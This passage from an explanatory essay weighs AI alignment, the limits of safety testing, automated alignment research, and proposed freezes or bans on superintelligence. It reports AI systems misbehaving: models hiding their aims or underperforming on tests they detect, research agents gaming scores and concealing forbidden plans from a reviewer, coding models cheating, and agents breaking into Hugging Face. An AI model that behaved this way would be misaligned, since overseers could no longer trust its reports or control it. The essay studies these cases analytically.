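Großmann's argument about the surrounding world is stronger. Ensign and colleagues studied predictive policing, in which software sends officers to areas where police have recorded crime. More officers record more crime, so the software sends still more officers, and this can escalate even when police record crime accurately wherever they are. The software does what its designers specified, and the harm comes from the feedback between the software and the city. Großmann infers that developers would have to establish alignment separately for single systems, groups of systems and the society that uses them.

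### Fair procedures and smaller aims

A common reply to the disagreement over values is that nobody has to resolve it. The philosopher Iason Gabriel (*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, 2020) argued that the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, whether or not those principles are the true ones. Gabriel and Keeling (*A Matter of Principle?*, 2025) developed this into the view that AI should follow whatever principles a fair process produces. They reject two simpler targets, human intentions and the rule that AI be helpful, honest and harmless, because they think neither gives a system enough guidance when it works in many domains and for several parties at once.

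Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but objects that it replaces the search for the right values with a search for a fair process. People who disagree about abortion may also disagree about who should vote on the rules and by what majority.

Even if people agreed on the principles an AI should follow, how to apply them would remain open. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) cites findings that in a substantial share of the human preference data used to train models, the principles conflict or favour neither answer, so whoever labels the data has to use judgement. The philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examined three current alignment methods: crowdsourcing moral judgements, training on human ratings, and training on a written constitution. They concluded that where reasonable people disagree, none of the three gives an AI's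 controversial answers enough justification or political legitimacy, according to *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, a summary by their research group, MINT.

All these objections would apply equally to courts and parliaments. People have never settled what fairness requires or how every clause of a law applies, yet they govern themselves, partly because they can overturn a bad ruling later. If a powerful AI misapplied a principle, they might have less chance to reverse the mistake. So the fair-process reply works best for systems that people can still correct, and it depends on someone having solved the problem of keeping them correctable.

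Avoiding catastrophe needs far less agreement. Nearly everyone, whatever their views on religion or property, wants to stay alive and keep control of their own future. Carlsmith's modest definition of a solution, under which people avoid losing control and can use a system's main abilities safely, takes hardly any position on contested values. Großmann answers that this assumes people can identify catastrophic risks in advance, whereas small changes in a complex society can grow and cross thresholds that nobody foresaw. He imagines a small group of hackers attempting a break-in who face unfamiliar software and would normally give up. An aligned AI explains the architecture, interprets logs and adapts code for them. Each piece of help is permissible on its own, but together they make the break-in possible.

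That danger is real, and stronger systems would make it worse. But systems far below superintelligence already pose it, and societies handle it like other misuse, through policing, security and liability. The danger doesn't mean that people need a complete theory of value before they can build a system that won't take control from them. Without a settled target, alignment would stay unsolved mainly for those who want an AI to carry out humanity's values in full, and a halt until that was possible would probably never end. Großmann does not recommend such a halt. He worries that waiting for a solution that may never come will delay measures that are already needed.

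### No conclusive test

Even a modest target is of little use to a regulator who can't tell whether a system meets it. Under inspection, a system that hides its aims will behave just as a safe one would. Models can also often tell when they are being tested and behave differently.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a simple model in which a system's chance of failing each safety test equals the risk that it would cause a catastrophe. Such tests quickly expose terrible systems, since one with a 95 per cent risk fails 19 times in 20, but they are poor at distinguishing moderate risks. A system with a 10 per cent risk passes 90 per cent of the time, and one with a 20 per cent risk passes 80 per cent. If a system were equally likely to have either risk at the start, and its risk did not change, ten passes in a row would raise the probability that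 it has the 10 per cent risk to only about 76 per cent.

Bostrom's model assumes that riskier systems fail tests more often. If a dangerous system conceals its aims well enough to pass as often as a safe one, passing is no evidence either way, however many such tests it passes. Researchers would need a different kind of evidence that can distinguish a concealing system from an honest one. At present the main hope for this is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network.

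Matthew Barnett, a critic of long pauses, saw no way to prove a new AI system safe in a strict sense, because the main worry is a system that hides its intentions even from close examination. If governments demanded such a proof, he doubted that developers could provide it within decades, or perhaps even centuries, without an extraordinary breakthrough in interpretability. He therefore expected governments to extend a temporary moratorium by default.

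Barnett was guessing about the future of a young science, and his conclusion depends on the word "prove". A regulator who accepted a low estimated risk would have an easier task but would still have to estimate that risk, usually by combining several kinds of imperfect evidence. Bowkis and colleagues explain why the combination can mislead even when every result is correct. Suppose each of five checks misses a dangerous system one time in ten. If the checks fail independently, all five will miss it once in 100,000 cases. If they share a blind spot, all five could miss it one time in ten. Alignment researchers share assumptions and methods, and AI agents that do the research share their training data and sometimes their weights (the numbers a network learns in training). Bowkis and colleagues know of no good method for estimating how much such evidence overlaps.

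### Research that slows down

Progress in most fields gets harder once people have solved the easier problems. Bostrom builds this into a model of how the risk from launching advanced AI falls over time. In Phase 1, nobody has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), so safety researchers must work on weaker systems and on theory. Phase 2 begins when AGI exists but nobody has deployed it at scale. Researchers can then examine the real system, change it, run it under restraint and use its abilities in their own work. He expects Phase 2 to bring a burst of progress for weeks or months (2a), about another year of fast progress (2b), several years at roughly the old pace (2c), and then very slow fundamental research that goes on indefinitely (2d).

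The risk of catastrophe at time *t* is p(t) = p₀e^(−R(t)), where p₀ is the starting risk and R(t) is the total progress so far. To get R(t), we multiply each phase's yearly rate of progress by its length and add the results. The table gives an example with a starting risk of 50 per cent. The phases are Bostrom's, but the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Phase | Length | Fall in risk, as a yearly rate | Risk at the end |
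|---|---|---|---|
| 1: weaker systems and theory | 10 years | 5% | 30% |
| 2a: first work on the real system | 3 months | 70% | 22% |
| 2b: continued fast progress | 1 year | 30% | 16% |
| 2c: harder problems | 5 years | 5% | 12% |
| 2d: slow fundamental research | no end | 0.5% | 1% after about 500 more years |

In this example the risk falls from 50 to 12 per cent in a little over sixteen years, and then takes five centuries to reach 1 per cent. A society that insisted on 1 per cent would in practice live under a permanent freeze, even though its researchers never stopped making progress.

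A freeze that forbade AGI would make things worse in one respect, because Phase 2 would never begin. Researchers would enter the freeze with a 30 per cent risk and without the fast gains that come from studying the real system. If they kept reducing the risk by 5 per cent a year, it would still reach 1 per cent in about 66 more years. But easy problems run out in Phase 1 as well. Suppose the risk falls by 5 per cent in the first year of the freeze and each later year's percentage fall is a tenth smaller than the one before. The falls then shrink so fast that the risk approaches 18 per cent but never drops below it.

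Bostrom's model doesn't assume this levelling off, since its slow tail eventually brings the risk below any level above zero. Nobody has measured which pattern is closer to the truth. Bostrom chose his phases because they seemed plausible, to work out what length of delay would serve people now alive, and there is no year-by-year record of superintelligence risk to compare them with.

There are also reasons to think research would continue to make progress under a freeze. Scientific progress is sometimes sudden, because a new theory can make a whole class of hard problems easy. Researchers can also create some dangers in weaker models, as they already do with "model organisms", models in which they deliberately bring out misbehaviour to study it. How much of this research a freeze would allow depends on where it sets the limit on capability. If the limit were just below superintelligence,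 researchers could examine systems very like the ones they fear. With a limit at the 2023 level, they would have to extrapolate from much weaker systems and couldn't check their conclusions without breaking the freeze.

### What researchers believed in 2026

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years, and dedicated a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to the problem. The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and scale up its work with vast amounts of computing power. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team. The four years end in July 2027, and success by then looks very unlikely. Singh (2026) reports in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub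 Pachocki, wrote in early September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He still proposed automated researchers as one way forward.

The same week, Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in the company's alignment methods, endorsed the warnings of Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned. Hubinger wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to have one.

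Others had become much more hopeful. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, an article from early 2026, describes two changes of mind. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and lead author of the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even assuming that alignment research makes no further progress. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he thought current methods would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

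They are optimistic partly because language models learn from human writing. In 2019 researchers still debated whether anyone could get a machine to understand human values at all. A system like AlphaGo Zero, which mastered Go by playing millions of games against itself, had no obvious way to learn those values. Garriga-Alonso says that models trained on human text now understand human values "fairly innately". This is an advance, but the Hugging Face break-in showed that understanding what people want does not guarantee acting on it.

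The other part is the case for iteration. Leike, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as the models improve. Garriga-Alonso argues that this should continue because new models need enormous investment, they improve fairly slowly during training, and progress has been smooth. No single model should therefore gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, so developers can fail many times and learn from each failure. Bowkis and colleagues deny that alignment has safe feedback loops of this kind.

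Both can be right about different systems. Iteration works while failures are visible and survivable, as most have been so far. Leike himself says researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", since the models aren't really superhuman yet. Hubinger agrees that overseeing systems smarter than people is the crucial problem. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, says that simple methods of using AI to help oversee stronger models have worked better than he expected, but that much of this will stop working once models are far beyond human level.

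A permanent freeze would also prevent iteration, in which developers learn from each generation of models by building a slightly stronger one and seeing what goes wrong. If Leike and Garriga-Alonso are right that people will solve alignment this way, a freeze would rule out the method that works. Carlsmith's case-by-case approval would let iteration continue, but it would mean accepting some risk at every step.

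The estimates of danger are hard to compare, because they concern different events.

| Who | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| David Dalrymple, January 2026 | 5–8% | Human extinction from AI, with no further progress on alignment |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 7% | Existential risk from misalignment, given political will for international coordination and large investment in safety |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
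| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | AI killing all humans within the next decade |

Dalrymple and Greenblatt give similar numbers, but Greenblatt's is for a world that tries hard and Dalrymple's is for one in which alignment research stands still. All the figures in the table are personal judgements, and Dalrymple made his before the Hugging Face break-in. They don't measure whether alignment can be solved, because someone could put extinction at 5 per cent if they expect weak safeguards to suffice or governments to stop the race in time. Even the lowest figure is far above the risk people accept from nuclear reactors. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible, but that companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer to match that risk.

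### Automating the research

If research is slow because it needs scarce experts, AI might do it instead. Chen, Wen and Kirchner published the most detailed test of this idea in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). Two of the three work at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, and the automated researchers they tested were copies of Claude Opus 4.8.

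They chose ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), invented facts and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards). For each, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five automated researchers then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results, and trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks, and the researchers shared their findings and tried again. The automated researchers could not copy answers from a stronger model, and any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities was disqualified.

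The score measured what share of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one the new training closed. A model that went from 60 to 70 per cent, for example, closed a quarter of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores using a geometric mean, so a method that failed to make progress on just one benchmark scored zero overall. This discouraged the agents from fixing one symptom and ignoring the rest.

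For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and, in almost every case, to longer conversations in which another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour. But the improvements were partial. In two runs on sycophancy with the full set-up, the agents closed 23 and 29 per cent of the gap.

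Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. They submitted thirty ideas covering seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors the automated researchers, because the humans could not see results and revise their ideas, while each automated score is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The difference in cost may matter more than the difference in performance. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human.

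In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained a slightly stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours on the task and used about 2,400 training examples. The early version then scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten failures, against 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. This resembles the chain that OpenAI had in mind in 2023, where each generation helps to align the next. But Sonnet 5 was close in ability to the model it trained, which had already received some training relevant to alignment.

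A monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent). Most of them had resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance, but eight had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

The study is good evidence that AI can speed up work on failures that people already know how to measure. It provides little evidence about concealed aims, for which nobody has a reliable benchmark, and Chen and colleagues limit their claims accordingly. Bowkis and colleagues would add that automated researchers might make the problems people can't measure harder to solve. Training rewards AI agents for work that human reviewers approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones reviewers can't see. An agent may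 also make mistakes that no human would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested.

Chen and colleagues also expect the pace to slow. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour. But some failures may appear only after days of independent work, and each attempted fix would then need a long, expensive run. They fear that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. A freeze would remove that worry by holding capability still. Cheap automated researchers could keep working under the ceiling for as long as they were funded, and could make the permitted systems much more reliable. But whether the freeze could ever end safely depends on whether they could also produce trustworthy evidence about systems that nobody is allowed to build.

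### What decades of failure would show

People living under a halt would want to know whether to keep waiting. Each year without a solution is some evidence that none exists. They could use Bayes' rule to calculate how much each year should lower the probability that one exists, but they would first have to assume a starting probability and a yearly chance of finding a solution if there is one.

As an illustration, suppose that there is a 20 per cent chance that alignment is unsolvable, and that if it is solvable, researchers have a 3 per cent chance of solving it in any given year. The probability that a solvable problem survives ten years of work is 0.97 to the power of 10, or about 0.74. The probability that alignment is unsolvable, given ten years of failure, is then

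0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.74) ≈ 0.25.

A decade of failure therefore raises the probability that alignment is unsolvable from 20 per cent to only about 25 per cent. After fifty years, a solvable problem would still be open about 22 per cent of the time, so the probability of unsolvability reaches about 53 per cent. Even then there would still be a case for research, because the chance of a solution in the following ten years would be about 12 per cent, compared with 21 per cent at the outset.

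The result depends heavily on the yearly chance of finding a solution if one exists. If a freeze deprived researchers of the systems they needed to study and that chance fell to 0.5 per cent, fifty years of failure would raise the probability that alignment is impossible only from 20 per cent to about 24 per cent. People would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the problem can be solved.

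## What a capability ceiling would allow and forbid

How much researchers could still learn under a freeze depends on what the freeze forbids. "Freezing AI" can mean at least four rules: a cap on the computation used to train a model, a cap on the abilities a model shows in tests, a ban on a particular combination of properties, or a ban on superintelligence alone. A compute cap at the level of early 2023 would have prevented anyone from training today's leading chatbots. Developers could keep building stronger systems under a ban on superintelligence alone, as long as regulators judged that those systems were not superintelligent.

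Carlsmith points out that besides stopping dangerous projects, restraint requires governments to have a way to approve safe ones and to leave room for alignment research. He warns that shutting down nearly all AI development can neglect both.

### A cap on training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For a language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the network's weights) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A cap of 10²⁵ would allow that model but forbid one twice its size trained on the same text.

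Regulators can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, which they cannot do with its abilities. But compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. In 2025 researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI models of DNA to design working viruses, which infect bacteria and not people. Training those models took far less than 10²⁵ operations, so a cap at that level would have allowed them. Better training methods also get more out of the same compute, so a cap that is never lowered would permit stronger models every year.

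A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026 would temporarily pause development of AI systems above a compute threshold. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and the head of a new federal department would adjust the figure every year. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about twice that. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system. Taken literally, this would stop a developer from retraining a covered model to correct a fault that users had discovered.

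### A cap on measured abilities

Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, argued that people could lose control even of an aligned system if it went far beyond what they can understand. Their limits would rise as safety techniques and human capabilities improve, whereas a freeze would use the same kind of measurement but keep the limit fixed.

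As its main measure OpenAI suggested perplexity, which People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports the company regards as its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model goes through a passage of *N* tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that really came next, then

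perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and raising that probability to one in four would lower its perplexity to 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a ceiling on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories cannot easily compare their perplexity scores and that perplexity does not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because the company calculated them on its internal code. OpenAI would therefore combine perplexity with other evaluations, and wants the first threshold to depend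 on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does.

Tests of particular abilities, such as breaking into a computer network, measure the danger more directly. A ceiling based on these tests would let a developer use any amount of compute as long as the finished model stayed below the limits. But the developer has to build the model before anyone can test it. A low score also shows only that the testers failed to get a better performance from the model. The model may have detected the test and deliberately underperformed, or its developer may have trained it to do badly on the abilities that regulators measure.

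### A ban on one combination of properties

*Keep the Future Human* (2025) argues that governments should forbid AI systems that are high in autonomy, generality and intelligence at once. Autonomy here is the ability to pursue goals with little human direction, generality is the range of tasks a system can take on, and intelligence is how well it does them. Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who wrote it, heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from powerful technologies.

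AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is extremely capable but does one thing and takes no action by itself. A driverless car is autonomous and competent, but only at driving. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject is general and capable, but leaves it to the user to act. Aguirre would allow all of these and have developers make them much better. He objects to systems that are autonomous, general and capable all at once, because they can replace people instead of helping them and would be the hardest to supervise or stop.

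His policy has several parts:

- developers would have to account for the compute they use;
- no one could train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations, or run one at more than 10²⁰ operations per second (very roughly the peak output of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips);
- companies and their executives would be liable for harm from systems high in all three properties, even without proof of negligence, while developers of more limited tools would face milder rules;
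- safety requirements would become stricter with each of the three properties that a system has to a high degree.

The compute caps are a backstop. Liability and safety requirements are meant to push companies towards tools well before any developer reaches the caps.

Autonomy is the weak point of this scheme because it is easy to add afterwards. In an afternoon, a programmer can turn a general chatbot into an agent by writing a short program that repeatedly feeds its answers back to it and connecting it to a web browser. A ban on the combination would therefore have to cover the people who use models as well as the companies that train them. Systems with this combination have also appeared since Aguirre wrote. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were general, highly capable and working with little supervision. Governments that adopted his rule now would have to withdraw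 or restrict existing systems, which is politically much harder than stopping new ones.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and his colleagues proposed a more radical kind of tool in 2025. Their "Scientist AI" would have no goals of its own and take no actions. One part of it would generate theories that might explain the available data and estimate how probable each theory is. Another part would answer questions by weighing the theories together. Suppose there are two theories of a disease, with probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent, and a drug would work with a probability of 90 per cent if the first is true and 20 per cent if the second is. The system would report

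0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69,

or 69 per cent. A system that simply adopted the likelier theory would report 90 per cent and hide the doubt.

Bengio and his colleagues want to use such a system for research and as a guardrail on AI agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and a simple program would block the action if the estimate was too high. This resembles the "judge" that Melo and colleagues assumed in their design, except that it gives a probability instead of a yes or no. Somebody would still have to specify what counts as harm. Someone could also build an agent around a Scientist AI by repeatedly asking it which action is most likely to achieve some goal and carrying out the answers. So this proposal, too, depends on controlling how people use the system.

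Tools might also deliver less than their supporters hope. A lot of valuable work, such as running a laboratory or a large software project, consists of thousands of small decisions in sequence, and if a person has to approve each one, the work goes only as fast as that person. Tools do best on hard problems whose answers people can check and then use, such as predicting protein shapes. The benefits lost under this kind of ceiling would depend largely on how much of medicine and science consists of such problems.

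### A ban on superintelligence alone

The campaign group ControlAI wants a narrower law. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, its founder, Andrea Miotti, writes that AI in general is vital for defence, science and the economy, and that slowing all of it down would not remove the danger of superintelligence. ControlAI has given congressional offices in both US parties a draft bill that he says would prohibit superintelligence and let other development continue.

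A law that sets a capability ceiling has to define that ceiling, and neither the British nor the American legislators used the usual definition, which compares AI with the best humans.

| Text | What counts as superintelligence | When the ban ends |
|---|---|---|
| UK bill, from ControlAI's draft | AI able to do serious damage to national security by overpowering or evading the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police | No end date and no procedure for lifting it |
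| Sanders and Casar, summary of 3 September | AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | Permanent |
| Sanders and Casar, bill of 23 September | AI that beats humans in most domains or tasks, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Permanent, with a separate temporary pause on advanced AI |

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the UK bill, which ControlAI had drafted, on 8 September 2026. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes a definition from the bill that is nearly identical to the one in ControlAI's draft. Sobel had earlier proposed an amendment with a different definition, which ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* gives as AI that can compromise national security, escape human oversight and "upend international stability".

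Defining superintelligence by its power over the state captures what people fear, but a regulator cannot safely find out whether a system has that power. ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* therefore restricts "precursors" as well. It lists four skills: attacking computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies such as biological weapons. Developers would have to take precautions against any improvement in these skills that an expert would consider meaningful. Deliberately trying to improve them would count as facilitating superintelligence. Individuals could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

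The draft also makes automated AI research a crime, with the same penalties. The ban covers systems that shape the methods or aims of AI research without a person approving each important stage in advance, and it has no exception for alignment. A British laboratory that repeated the experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which copies of Claude devised and tested ways to correct misbehaviour, would risk prosecution unless people approved every stage. Perhaps that is justified to keep AI from improving itself, but a law described as a ban on superintelligence alone would then halt one of the more promising lines of safety research. It would also come close to freezing the four skills at their present level.

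The US definition raises a different difficulty, because its threshold is unclear. The first version, in Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Many people would say that the leading chatbots already meet that standard. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill itself covers only systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, which is a higher bar. That still leaves open whether the comparison is with an average adult or with the best specialist in each field, and the answer could move the ceiling by years of progress. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* observes that regulators would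 have to decide when improvements across enough abilities become unacceptable.

Neither bill sets a condition for ending its ban. The American pause would end once the new department was fully staffed and had clear rules, and companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, but the ban on superintelligence would remain. Landes notes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Congress would have to pass another law to undo it. A later British Parliament could likewise repeal the UK ban. Like most criminal laws, both bans would last until a majority voted to change them. An open letter of October 2025, quoted in a draft bill on data centres (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), did name conditions for lifting a prohibition: broad scientific consensus on safety, and public support.

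Neither bill is law. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the British government will not support Sobel's bill, though it is "exploring" narrower measures on national security. Private members' bills rarely pass without government support, and more than 70 parliamentarians have asked the prime minister to adopt Sobel's bill. The American bills, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, went to committee. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described them as unlikely to pass the Republican Congress in which Sanders and Casar introduced them. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Sanders plans to revive the legislation when the new Congress meets in January 2027. President Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight, could still veto it.

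### A ceiling at the level of late 2026

If governments had frozen AI at the end of 2026, the permitted systems would already have been remarkable. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. By November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had said he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, while working with Claude. Nobody had verified the proof when Common Dreams reported it, so it would be rash to assume that the permitted systems could help produce one.

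The evidence on software is firmer. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested could already run their own experiments for up to two days, although coding models from the same year still cheated on impossible tasks. A freeze would begin with this mixture of skill and unreliability, but developers could keep making the permitted models more dependable if the rules allowed retraining.

A ceiling at the current level of capability would leave some existing dangers in place. In an essay for Persuasion, Miotti recounts that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026 because of its skill at cyberattacks. He quotes General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency, as confirming that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Miotti is campaigning for a ban, and the quotation leaves out how much access and help the model had.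 The Hugging Face break-in is better evidence, because it was a real attack that outside investigators examined. It required no model more capable than those that existed in July. More than 1,000 OpenAI agents took part in the wider episode and exchanged tens of thousands of messages, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

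Governments could go further and act against existing systems. Under the American bill, the new department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, altered or disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The British draft would let the Home Secretary order a company to stop using a system for six months at a time, even if it had broken no rule. Such orders work on models that a company keeps on its own servers, but do little about open models, whose weights people have already downloaded and copied.

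A fixed ceiling would give defenders time they now lack. If attackers' models stopped improving, software companies could use equally good models to find and repair the weaknesses those models can exploit. Easy targets should then become scarcer, and cyberattacks would probably become more manageable over the years. A freeze at this level would help much less against someone who used a permitted model to design a pathogen, because nobody can patch the human body and a vaccine takes months to make and distribute.

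### Getting more from unchanged models

This reasoning wrongly assumes that attackers' models would become no more capable after the freeze. People can learn to get much better work out of a model without changing its weights. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google demonstrated this in 2022 with a set of school mathematics problems. They raised their largest model's score from about 18 per cent to about 57 per cent without retraining it, by giving it examples in the prompt that showed the working instead of only the answers.

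Repetition helps too. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, and someone can recognise a correct solution, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, fifty independent attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds to about 92 per cent. Real attempts are not fully independent, so the gains are usually smaller, but they can still be large. Bradley Brown and colleagues reported in 2024 that a model which fixed 15.9 per cent of a set of real software faults in one attempt could fix 56 per cent when given 250 attempts. This method needs a way to tell which attempts succeeded, and attackers often have one because they can see whether a break-in worked.

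People can also give a model a search engine, a memory for notes, or a program that divides a task among hundreds of copies and collects the results. Cheaper chips would make these methods more affordable every year, even if nobody trained another model. None of this would change the underlying model's perplexity, because it would predict text exactly as well as before.

The gains have limits. If a model has no chance of solving a problem, *p* is zero and more attempts won't help. Repetition also helps little when nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one, as with most long-range plans. No one knows how much latent ability the models of 2026 have, and people have kept finding new ways to use older models long after their release.

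A government that wanted to hold AI capability fixed would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Aguirre's cap on operations per second is one attempt, and the phrase about easy modification in the Sanders and Casar summary is another. Stricter rules would have to govern what programs people may write around a model and perhaps how they may prompt it, which would mean regulating millions of users instead of a few dozen laboratories. The alternative is to set the ceiling below the level that people fear and accept that abilities will rise under it. That requires estimating how far they could rise, which nobody can yet do with much confidence.

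## Keeping the ceiling in place as AI gets cheaper to build

Even if nobody found new ways to use old models, a fixed cap on training compute would permit stronger models every year. Algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods, lets developers reach the same capability with less computation. Chips also get cheaper, so more people can afford a training run of any given size.

### How fast the cap must fall

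Suppose training becomes *g* times as efficient each year. A capability that takes *C* operations today will take *C*/*g* in a year's time and *C*/*g*² the year after. To keep that capability out of reach, regulators have to lower the cap at the same rate:

cap(*t*) = cap(0) / *g*ᵗ,

where cap(0) is the starting cap and *t* is the number of years since.

The table applies this to a cap of 10²⁶ operations, assuming that an Nvidia H100 chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. At the start, a run at the cap would therefore take 10,000 chips about four months.

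| Yearly gain in efficiency (*g*) | Cap after ten years | Hardware for a run of that size |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 7 × 10²⁴ | 1,000 chips for about twelve weeks |
| 3 | 1.7 × 10²¹ | One chip for about twenty days |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | One chip for about half an hour |

After ten years, inspectors in the first case are still looking for a data centre, but in the other two they are looking for a single chip. No plausible inspection agency could find every such chip, so whether a compute cap can last even a decade depends mostly on whether governments can slow down research.

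Even slow progress adds up over longer periods. If efficiency improves by a factor of 1.3 a year, the cap would have to fall to about 2 × 10²⁰ operations after fifty years, which is a little over two days' work for one H100. At a factor of 3 a year, the formula gives a cap of about 140 operations, too few to train anything. Efficiency gains have to level off at some point, because any capability must need some minimum amount of computation. If the minimum for superintelligence is high, the cap could eventually settle at a level that inspectors can enforce indefinitely. If it is low, the cap will have to keep falling until it reaches ordinary computers. Nobody knows how high the minimum is, and for a permanent freeze this matters more than the exact rate of progress in the next few years.

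### How quickly training becomes more efficient

The usual figure for *g* is 3, from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues. They used data from 2012 to 2023 and looked only at pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Two studies from December 2025 suggest the rate is now higher.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as follows:

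*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*.

Here *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of *k* comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, each of which contains models that share the same methods and data and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. To match one year of that improvement with compute alone, a developer would have needed exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute.

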